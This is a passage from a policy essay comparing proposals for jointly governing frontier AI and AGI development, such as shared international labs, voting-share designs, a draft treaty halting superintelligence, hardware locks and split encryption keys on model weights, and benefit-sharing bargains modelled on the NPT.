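The Oxford *Blueprint*, by Abecassis and colleagues, instead proposes that middle-sized states build frontier models together without relying on either leader. Its main economic argument is that the members could split the fixed cost of training. If ten countries shared the $20.6 billion cluster that it projects for 2028, each would pay about $2 billion. But staying at the frontier requires many experiments and several large training runs, so the real cost would be much higher.

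Members of this partnership could contribute money, chips, data or staff. They might all get equal rights to use the models, or rights in proportion to their contributions. Appointed leaders would run the work at a few core sites with some freedom to act, because Abecassis and colleagues worry that seeking consensus for too long would slow it down. They leave the voting rule to the founders and do not ask anyone to stop building rival models. The project would therefore add a competitor to the race, though it would also give its members more bargaining power. It would depend on American chips at first.

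In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more ordinary companies, probably American, develop AGI and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy shares in them, without a new international organisation. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20%. Bostrom regards today's AI industry as a rough version of this model. To make it more reliable, the host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders to sell.

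A share of the profits need not bring an equal share of the votes. Bostrom illustrates this with three classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a company issued a million shares of the first class, 100,000 of the second and 1,000 of the third, each class would have a third of the votes, but the 1,000-vote class would receive less than 0.1% of the profits. If China bought 20% of all the shares, but only in the first class, it would have about 7% of the votes.

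The fifth and most detailed design is MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI", in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). American allies would form a coalition and negotiate with the United States, and other countries could join later. The project would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise carry out, so that it had a big enough lead to slow down when the risks grew.

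| Design | Members | Owners | Votes | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | any state that signs | the members together | no rule given | illegal above a compute limit |
| US-China laboratory | the United States and China | the two countries | no rule given | legal, but with fewer resources |
| Oxford *Blueprint* | middle-sized states | the members, by agreement | left to the founders | legal |
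| Open global investment | investors anywhere | shareholders | by number and class of shares | legal, unless the host government favours one company |
| Intelsat for AGI | nine founders, then others | states, companies and individuals | by equity, but only for states | members need permission above 10²⁷ FLOP |

### Who would control MacAskill's project

MacAskill's proposed founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four have important parts of the chip supply chain. Although Taiwan is home to the chipmaker TSMC, he leaves it out to make it easier for China to join. China could be a member but not a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse this.

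The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", roughly those that have neither attacked a member nor trained large models without permission. Half of this 10% would be divided equally among these countries and half in proportion to population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members, companies and individuals.

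Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the vote, can pass them alone. It can also block any decision. This is an even stronger position than it had in Intelsat after 1973.

Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company gets the contract, the main rules that the AI must follow, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and changes to the treaty. To reach two thirds, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points, slightly more than the 12.5 it needed in Intelsat. All nine founders together have 67%, only a third of a point above the threshold. If the eight smaller founders had equal stakes and any one of them refused, the other eight founders would have 65.1% and would need votes from new members or from the reserved 10%.

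Companies and individuals would receive profits on their equity but have no votes. MacAskill does not say whether their equity would still count towards the total when the project works out what two thirds is. Nor is it quite clear whether countries that receive part of the reserved 10% without joining could vote with it. The answers would make a large difference:

| What counts towards the total | United States | All nine founders |
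|---|---|---|
| all equity | 52% | 67% |
| all except the 23% for sale, if companies buy all of it | 67.5% | 87% |
| only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 100% |

In the second and third cases, the United States would have two thirds of the votes on its own. It could also have two thirds at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. If the reserved equity did not vote, states would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points to keep the United States below two thirds.

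As another safeguard, MacAskill's main text requires at least two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, which would stop the United States from acting alone however the project counted equity. The draft treaty in his appendix omits this rule. This may be an oversight, since he calls the plan work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, but anyone who used the draft would need to add the rule.

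Members need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, but the list of major decisions does not include granting that approval. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore use its simple majority to approve an American company's run.

Under these terms, China would have little influence. Even if it bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision alone, because that takes just over a third of the votes. It could block one with the support of most of the smaller founders, but nearly all of them are American allies. If China stayed out but remained in good standing, its part of the reserved equity would be about 0.9%. The plan is therefore mainly a way for the United States to share power with its allies.

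MacAskill also follows Intelsat in making the initial terms temporary. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat in 1973, but satellites had not given it the means to ignore its partners. AGI might make it strong enough to refuse to renegotiate. Under Powell's model, a declining partner should not rely on a promise to renegotiate in those circumstances.

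### Whether sharing a model ends the race

Goldstein and Salib's case for ending the race by sharing models rests on how cheaply a model can be copied. But a leader that hands over a copy also gives up its lead. If China will match an American model within seven months anyway, the United States loses little by sharing it, unless the next model could automate AI research. In that case, those seven months might be the most valuable thing the country has.

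Goldstein and Salib reply that a race also carries large risks, because the state that falls behind may attack and both states may neglect safety. They think a state that cooperates gives up only "a shot at ruling the world". This argument is convincing if both governments see the race as roughly even or very dangerous, but less so to a government that expects to win and thinks the danger is exaggerated.

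Goldstein and Salib think the joint laboratory solves the problem of secret projects because neither country could beat it alone. Suppose the two countries have equal amounts of compute and each gives the laboratory 80% of its chips. Even if both secretly used the rest for their own projects, the laboratory would have eight times as many chips as either project.

A government running a secret project could build on the laboratory's newest model, since it would already have the model and its own researchers would know how the laboratory had made it. The plan even allows each country to fine-tune its own version, and developers now get large gains in reasoning and programming from further training of the base model. One side could therefore pull ahead without breaking any rule. To prevent that, the two countries would have to share their fine-tuned versions as well, or at least let each other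 test them.

A ban on outside projects would help, but it would need inspectors. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about nine and a half months to reach MacAskill's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, so intelligence agencies would have a good chance of finding a site built for the purpose. They might not notice the same run in a large data centre that was already serving customers.

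A joint project can also make secret work harder because it uses up the people and chips that a rival project would need. Bostrom doubts that any currently feasible international project would be large enough to have a commanding lead, so states would also have to ban competing work. He suggests that if they were willing to do that for a joint project, they might also be willing to do it for a company in which they could all hold shares. But China would probably find it easier to close its own laboratories for a project it helped to run than for an American company.

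### Spies inside the project

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) calls a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals have cooperated on the International Space Station and on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, but those projects have few military uses. Frontier AI has many, and Belfield considers the risk of espionage and theft too high.

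Part of this objection does not apply to Goldstein and Salib's plan. If both countries are entitled to the joint model, neither needs to steal it from the other. Goldstein and Salib even see a benefit in American and Chinese researchers exchanging ideas. Espionage would still be a risk for anything a country kept outside the laboratory, such as a military version of the model or an unfinished chip design. American staff could learn about Chinese projects from their Chinese colleagues, and vice versa.

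The laboratory would also have to keep outsiders from getting its models, which would be difficult with a mixed staff. Belfield explains that many secure government facilities hire only citizens and reject people with close relatives in a hostile country, because that country could threaten the relatives. Under such rules, each government would exclude half the staff of a US-China laboratory. The two intelligence services could vet everyone together, but each would then learn a great deal about the other side's scientists.

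Allied projects are vulnerable to spies too. Klaus Fuchs, who passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen in the British team at Los Alamos. But several other Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project were Americans, so a purely national project would not have been safe either. Belfield points out that the United States has shared very sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand for decades. He would put the allied project's clusters in the United States, under American security.

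That would protect the models from outsiders but leave the allies with little protection from the United States. MacAskill would put half of the computing power in the United States and spread the rest among the other founders. With equal shares, each would host about 6%. If Washington seized the data centres on its territory, it would have eight times as much compute as any of its partners. This is far from the balance that the consultants wanted in 1946, when they proposed spreading the plants so that no country would gain by seizing those on its territory.

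### How slowly a joint project would decide

International organisations are often slow to set up. Intelsat's founders took about two years to agree on temporary terms after the US Congress passed its law, and another four years to replace them. Bostrom thinks a company could start much sooner because the laws on shares and property already exist. Governments could sign a treaty about it later.

A project can start before governments agree on its final rules. COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the members signed the temporary agreement, and the satellite went into orbit in 1965. If governments hired an existing AI company, as MacAskill suggests, its researchers could keep working while diplomats negotiated the terms.

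Quick decisions are harder to make once the project is running. Belfield considers several voting systems, including consensus, one vote per state, and votes that partly depend on money, as in the International Monetary Fund. He expects all of them to risk gridlock or a vote that goes against the United States. He thinks Washington would more likely make the decisions after consulting its allies, who could always threaten to leave. His model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies whose level of access depended on what they paid. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

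Voting rules that protect the smaller members also make it easier to delay decisions. MacAskill's compromise is to let the United States decide routine matters alone and require broad support for the few decisions that matter most. However, some of those decisions could be urgent. If a rival released a dangerous model, the project would need two thirds of the votes within days to deploy a defence against it.

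Delay can be useful. Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to stop until it can show that its models are safe, and a member's veto could serve the same purpose. But delay helps only if no competitor is close behind. Otherwise, the joint project would lose its lead and no longer have time to be cautious.

### One project instead of several

A single project could also become too powerful. If the US government merged the leading American laboratories into an allied project, the number of Western frontier developers would fall from about four to one, by Belfield's count. A mistake in the project's training methods would then affect every model, and there would be no competitor to expose it. Whoever took control of the project would control the best AI available.

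Belfield replies that the cost of training is concentrating the industry anyway, and that several governments would watch each other more closely than a company's managers do. He ranks an allied project above a private or purely national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and protection against misuse, but second for security and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgement and compare only Western projects. China might see little difference between an American monopoly and an allied one.

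Forethought makes a similar argument about dictatorship. Each member of a coalition would fear losing power to the others and demand checks. It is also less likely that most members' leaders want to become dictators than that one leader does. But those checks depend on the voting rules. If the United States could outvote everyone else, the coalition would do little to restrain an American president who wanted to misuse the project.

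The founders would not represent the world well either. MacAskill's nine have about 9% of the world's population but would hold 67% of the equity. He admits this is unjust to most people but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give several countries a real say over AGI. MAGIC is open to every state but specifies no voting rule, so it is impossible to tell how much influence a small state would have.

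Bostrom argues that private investment would spread ownership more widely than an American government project, which would exclude about 96% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If every American owned an equal part of a national project and nobody else owned any, it would be about 0.96. Private investment would therefore be less unequal, but ownership would be extremely unequal in both cases, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on their governments or charities to buy them on their behalf.

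Shareholders would also need protection from the host government. Bostrom hopes that rich and influential investors in many countries would oppose a seizure, and he would spread data centres abroad to make one harder. A Chinese fund would have good reason to be sceptical, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022 after it invaded Ukraine. Washington could freeze Chinese shares in an AI company just as quickly if the United States and China came close to war.

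Promises and votes are therefore weak protection against the country that hosts most of the machines. MacAskill would add physical safeguards by dividing the encrypted model weights among the founding states and giving those states switches to shut down the data centres.

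## National ownership under joint control

States can also share control of machines they own separately, so that each needs the others' consent for certain steps. How this works in practice depends mostly on what happens when the states disagree. Between 1945 and 1951, European and occupying governments tried three rules for handling such disagreements.

### Coal, steel and two occupied countries

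In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and West German coal and steel production under one authority. Armies needed both materials, and he wanted to make war between the two countries "materially impossible". Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg joined them, and in April 1951 the six signed the treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community.

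The treaty left mines and steelworks with their owners but gave powers over them to a High Authority of nine people, no more than two from any one country. Its members decided by majority and could not take orders from their governments. It could tax output, lend money for new plants, examine investment plans, block mergers and fine companies. In a crisis, it could also set production quotas if the member governments consented.

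West Germany accepted these powers partly because France accepted them too. The Community replaced a body that had allocated coal and steel from Germany's Ruhr region since 1949 and had bound only Germany.

The High Authority had less power over governments than over companies. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked for quotas, but France and West Germany refused. The European Commission, which inherited its powers, did impose steel quotas from 1980 to 1988.

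A similar body for AI could leave Google and Huawei with their owners, but forbid a new data centre or fine a company for an unapproved training run. Washington and Beijing would be much less likely to accept majority decisions than France and West Germany were. West Germany had no army in 1951, and both it and France relied on the United States for protection. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan by the same six states to put their armies under joint command. Governments seem more willing to share control of the industries that supply their armies than of the armies themselves, and frontier AI could be both a supply industry and part of the armed forces.

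The four powers that occupied Germany in 1945 were already becoming rivals. Their commanders formed the Allied Control Council, which could act only if all four agreed, but each commander had full authority in his own zone. That autumn France, which feared a strong German state, blocked the central German departments that the other three had agreed to create. The commanders went on running their zones separately. The Soviet commander walked out in March 1948, and by the end of 1949 there were two German states. The four powers kept running a narrower joint body, the air safety centre in Berlin, until 1990.

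In Austria, the same four powers changed the rule in June 1946. Most Austrian laws then took effect after 31 days unless all four objected, though constitutional laws still needed approval from all four. That summer, Austria's parliament nationalised much of the country's heavy industry. The Soviet Union objected but could not stop the law. It did, however, keep control of the plants it had seized in its zone. Austria stayed united and regained full independence in 1955. The voting rule was probably only one reason, because Austria also had a single government from the start and mattered less to both sides.

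In Germany, an objection from one power left each of them free to act alone, while in Austria it usually changed nothing. A rule that let large training runs go ahead unless both Washington and Beijing objected would restrain neither of them. If both had to approve a run before it could start, any disagreement would delay it.

### A joint veto over a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction, has published a detailed draft treaty that makes a pause the default. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for governments that share this fear. They acknowledge that there is no political will for it yet.

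An Executive Council would govern the agreement. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. Each could also veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. The Council could amend the agreement without the consent of countries that are not on it.

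The limits on training depend on the size of the run and on whether it creates a new model or modifies one from before the agreement:

| Size of the run | New model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | free | free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | needs approval | needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | needs approval | banned |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned | banned |

American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The run could use only methods on an approved list.

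The ban on training new models starts at a thousandth of the compute limit in MacAskill's plan. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is above the ban's threshold, so DeepSeek could not legally train it again. People could still use existing models, including the 50 to 100 that were already above the threshold in mid-2025.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site within 120 days. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in about seven hours.

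Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods could make a permitted training run dangerous. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations.

The two governments would therefore share control over a halt to frontier AI development. The Council would have no frontier model to direct and no profits to divide, so its members would have much less to agree on than the owners of a joint laboratory. The veto would also protect the halt, because neither country could permanently loosen the limits without the other's consent. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

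The veto is less helpful when a Council member cheats. The Council must agree by consensus to a surprise inspection, and apparently also to a finding that someone has broken the agreement. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of itself or a finding against itself. Baruch tried to avoid this problem in 1946 by limiting the veto.

Scher and colleagues rely partly on each country's intelligence agencies to solve this. They would also let any member with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence act alone to sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb it. The other members would promise not to retaliate. So the agreement would still depend on the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

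### Who gains from the exit terms

The draft agreement has no end date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over its larger clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable. Scher and colleagues admit that this goes further than the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties. This condition could be enforced against a small country, but nobody could easily force the United States to give up most of the world's AI chips.

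Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined how earlier arms control and environmental treaties end. The treaties mostly set out how a single state could leave, and none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends that a limit on training compute last five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A state could also leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre took that long to build, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

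The terms for ending the halt affect each side's bargaining power. Suppose the United States expects to win if the race resumes. If the halt continues until both countries agree to end it, China can ask for chips or a share of future profits in return for its consent. If the halt ends on a fixed date unless both agree to extend it, the United States can wait, and China has to offer something to get an extension.

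Other conditions can give a single state even more leverage. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions only after creating a global AI project. Finke points out that if a particular state had to take part in that project, it could keep the halt in force by staying out. Finke also considers ending the halt after a period without AI accidents, but a state that wanted the halt to continue could cause one.

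A fixed end date has another danger. If the world's AI computing capacity kept doubling every nine months, it would be about 100 times as large after five years. Growth would probably be slower with frontier training banned, but companies could still prepare for the ban's end. Both countries might then start enormous training runs at once, and Powell's model suggests that such a sudden shift in power could lead to war.

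### Switches held by several states

A state can break a promise not to start a training run, but it could not so easily run chips that stop working without its rival's permission. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how this could work:

1. The manufacturer seals each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small security processor. The processor holds a public key for each approving state, which lets it recognise that state's digital signature.
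2. The states agree on rules, such as a maximum size for training runs, and each signs them with a secret key.
3. The processor accepts the rules only if every approving state has signed them.
4. The rules expire after a set time, perhaps three months.
5. If the chip has not received newly signed rules by then, it locks.

A kill switch that depends on a shutdown command is easier to defeat than permission that expires on its own, because the host country can cut the network connection before the command arrives. Cutting the connection does not stop permission from expiring.

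But any approving state could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting a majority extend the existing rules. With three approving states, two could still act together against the third. With only the United States and China, a majority requires both. If one signature is enough for an extension, either country can keep its chips running under old rules that the other wants to tighten. If an extension needs both signatures, either can shut down the other's AI industry by refusing to sign.

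Locked chips could still run small jobs and previously approved models, so hospitals and banks would keep their AI services during a dispute. The veto would mainly block new development.

Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" does not specify whether any of its nine founders could use the kill switches alone. If they all could, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the project would have about a 9% chance of a shutdown every year.

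Each side would also worry that the other had built a secret way around the lock. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the chip if their results differ. Inspectors could also test one in every thousand finished chips in detail. If someone had altered 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

A lock is most dangerous when only one side has learned to break it. That side could refuse to sign new rules and disable its rival's chips while its own kept running. Aarne and Petrie think that using the security processors only to prove each side's compliance would probably be more stable. If one state cheated, the other could then abandon the limits immediately, without first unlocking its own chips.

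They also calculate that even a 10% risk of catastrophe in a race could be enough to keep both sides in an agreement. The result depends heavily on how much each side values winning. In a simplified version of their model, the current balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing. A state that cheats faces a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if none occurs, has a 75% chance of winning. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so it gains almost nothing by cheating. If winning is worth 2, the expected payoff rises to 1.35, and the agreement probably fails.

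### Weights that no state can open alone

States could also encrypt the model's weights and divide the key so that a set number of holders would have to combine their parts to recover it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a key this way in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis at 7, and each holder gets one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic. A system that requires six holders uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

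MacAskill wants two thirds of the nine founders to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights, if this is technically feasible. Six founders would therefore have to combine their parts of the key, and any four could block decryption. The United States would need five partners, even though it would have 52% of the votes. Any six of the eight allied founders could decrypt the weights without it.

The divided key protects the weights only while they are encrypted. A data centre normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever controls the machines might then copy them. A state with an unencrypted copy no longer needs the other founders' parts of the key. The other founders cannot withdraw their consent, control how that state uses the model or stop it from training the model further. They could encrypt the next version with a new key and shut down the project's data centres, but neither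 step would disable a copy running elsewhere.

Some processors reduce this risk by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside protected hardware. Nvidia has offered this feature since its H100 chip. The feature gives less protection against a host government, which can take the machines apart. In 2025, university researchers extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

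Several parties can also run a model together without any of them seeing its full weights, but this is very slow. In 2023 a system called PUMA, which split the calculation among three parties, took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion parameters. Frontier models are much larger, so the method is probably still impractical for them.

Several of the necessary components already exist. Digital signatures and secure processors are common, and organisations divide important keys among several people. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, has given seven people parts of a key that protects the backups of its most important signing key. Any five of them can help restore the signing key.

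No chipmaker appears to sell an AI chip that needs several governments' permission to run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists several technical problems that engineers would first have to solve, and warns that early versions may be less secure. Belfield adds that it takes time to develop such features without making chips too expensive or inefficient.

Replacing chips without locks would also take time. If all new chips had locks and the world's computing power kept doubling every nine months, locked chips would provide seven eighths of it after 27 months. But the remaining eighth would equal the world's entire computing power when the change began, and Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of uncontrolled chips, not their share of the total.

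### Whose aims a shared system would serve

Even with reliable locks, the states would have to agree on what a shared system should do when their interests conflict. MacAskill suggests his project's AI should not be loyal to any single country or person. That would rule out a model that secretly served Washington, but it would not settle what the model should do if two members gave it conflicting instructions.

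Separate national versions, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would settle some disagreements. The Chinese version could follow Beijing's position on Taiwan and the American version could give a different answer. But separate versions would not help with decisions the owners have to make together, such as which research to run next in a shared data centre.

One country could also use tuning to give a model military skills or remove its safeguards. Under the limits Scher and colleagues propose, each government could veto the other's tuning runs above 10²² FLOP, but removing a model's safeguards can take far less compute.

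The owners might instead want a single system that gives weight to both countries' goals. In 2017 the AI researcher Andrew Critch studied how such a system should act when its owners have different beliefs about the world. He called a policy efficient if no alternative would look better to one owner without looking worse to the other, given each owner's initial beliefs.

Critch proved that an efficient policy must generally update the weight it gives each owner, multiplying it by the probability that the owner had assigned to what the system then observes. The owner whose predictions prove better therefore gains influence over time.

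Suppose the United States and China start with equal weights of 0.5. The United States gives a new research method an 80% chance of working, and China gives it 40%. If the method works, the American weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the Chinese weight 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, a ratio of two to one. The table shows the results as percentages.

| What happens | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| at the start | 50% | 50% |
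| the method works | 67% | 33% |
| the method fails | 25% | 75% |
| the method works, and so does a second one with the same forecasts | 80% | 20% |

These weights apply to each country's benefits, not to votes. If the United States had twice China's weight, the system would rank a project worth one unit to the United States above any project worth less than two units to China.

Both countries would accept this rule at the start because each expects to gain from it. In effect, they are betting influence over the system on their forecasts. The United States forecasts an 80% chance of ending up with 67% of the weight and a 20% chance of 25%, which averages 58%. China also expects an average of 58%, because it thinks the method will probably fail.

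Critch's result applies to an idealised system with explicit goals and beliefs. Developers cannot simply set how much weight today's models give each country's goals, so a treaty could not apply his rule directly. The result still suggests a problem for any system that two rivals are supposed to share equally. If they keep the weights equal, there may be another policy that both would prefer at the start. If they let the weights change, the country with better intelligence or better private models will probably gain influence.

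Sharing information would help, because owners with the same beliefs would keep the same weights. Otherwise, two wrong forecasts might leave China with only 20% of the weight in a system it had joined as an equal. It would then have a strong reason to demand new terms or use its shut-off switch.

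## Access and profits in return for not competing

A leading state could avoid quarrels over a shared system by keeping full control of its own and giving other states access and a share of the profits if they agree not to build one. The nuclear powers offered most of the world a similar bargain in the 1960s, and several AI proposals are explicitly modeled on it.

### What the nuclear bargain promised

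In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that countries with nuclear technology help others use it peacefully. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries, which promised not to use them for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to provide help and carry out inspections.

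The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 extended this bargain. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons. All other members gave up the right to make or acquire them and agreed to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they got a recognised right to peaceful nuclear technology, a promise of help with it, and a promise that the five would negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice.

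Most states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to acquire them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but only nine have it today. Three of those, India, Pakistan and Israel, never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the explanation, because Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection.

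The nuclear powers kept their promises less well. More than 20 countries without nuclear weapons run nuclear power stations, but the IAEA's main aid fund spends only about €100 million a year across roughly 150 countries. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the exporting countries agreed to restrict sales of the most sensitive equipment. In 2008 they exempted India from their main restriction, giving it much of the benefit of a bargain it had refused.

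Disarmament has been partial. The number of warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 now, but all five powers still have arsenals, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian ones expired in February 2026. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not forbid the nuclear powers from attacking other members. Those powers gave separate assurances on this, most with exceptions.

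The Soviet Union, the closest rival of the United States, helped write the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear weapons under it. An AI deal that put China among the states that agree not to compete would be closer to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected.

### Coalitions that lead first and offer a deal later

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a long essay by a former OpenAI researcher, proposes offering access and profits in return for not competing. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to run a government-led AGI project with its democratic allies and describes two offers to everyone else.

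One of Aschenbrenner's proposals is a deal with a broad group of countries, including non-democracies. The coalition developing superintelligence would share its peaceful benefits with these countries and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military value. Aschenbrenner compares this to Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

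The coalition would make the other offer, to China and other adversaries, only "when it becomes clear that the US will decisively win". The deal would involve "guaranteeing non-interference in their affairs, and sharing the peaceful benefits of superintelligence" in exchange for common safety rules and a ban on rival projects.

Aschenbrenner opposes an earlier treaty because he thinks a close race would tempt both sides to cheat. If a few months' lead could be decisive, a state could win by secretly starting a crash programme. He thinks a two-year lead would leave time for safety work, but a two-month lead would leave none. China's models trail by less than a year, so the conditions for his offer do not exist yet.

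Two years after the essay, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that most of the essay's technical forecasts were holding up, but most of its political advice had not been followed. The democracies had not formed the coalition Aschenbrenner wanted, and Washington had loosened its export controls. He does not appear to have published a revised offer.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a similar strategy in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies, which he called an "entente", to secure its chip supply, build AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with a growing number of countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. The remaining rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei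 also mentioned Atoms for Peace.

Amodei's conditions are more political than Aschenbrenner's, and he did not promise not to interfere with a rival's system of government. In January 2026 he advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder. The Chinese government could hardly rely on a promise of non-interference from a coalition with that aim.

By September 2026 Amodei no longer wanted the coalition to build as fast as it could. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for slower progress in three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". None of the steps offers access or profits. He still wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop the theft and distillation of American models, according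 to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) adds that he thinks the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves.

He kept that position in a second essay on 30 November, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

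Beijing's state-run Global Times called the September plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This suggests how Beijing might describe a concrete offer, though a newspaper's attack is not a government's answer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Both coalition strategies depend on the rival staying calm while it falls behind.

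### Chips for Peace

A bargain can also restrict how states build AI without reserving the work for one coalition. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that members commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. A member could still have its own frontier companies if they met the common safety standards.

Under the plan, a state that broke the rules could lose its membership, and with it access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, calculates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

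O'Keefe expects governments to be "quite jealous of their sovereignty over their domestic AI industries". He therefore proposes that an international body write the standards and each state put them into its own law. The body's experts and other members would check the results. He admits that this works best if private companies do most of the development, since a government may be reluctant to police its own military projects.

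Poorer countries could choose among cheaper access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe wants these countries to help write the terms from the start, because many think the IAEA's aid has fallen short.

He left open whether China could join. The threat of exclusion would lose most of its force if China built a large chip industry of its own, which it has not done so far.

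Other work on benefit sharing focuses less on rivals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, distinguishes between sharing resources such as compute, access to finished systems, and the money made from them. The choice matters because a leader can stop a payment or close an account in a day, but would find it much harder to recover chips from another country. None of the three necessarily gives the recipient a say in how the leader uses its AI.

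In 2020 O'Keefe and several co-authors proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output, which is now over $1 trillion a year. Companies might accept such a clause early, while each thinks it will probably never have to pay. A state could make a similar promise before it knows whether it will lead, although no court could force it to pay afterwards.

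### MacAskill's terms for states that stay out

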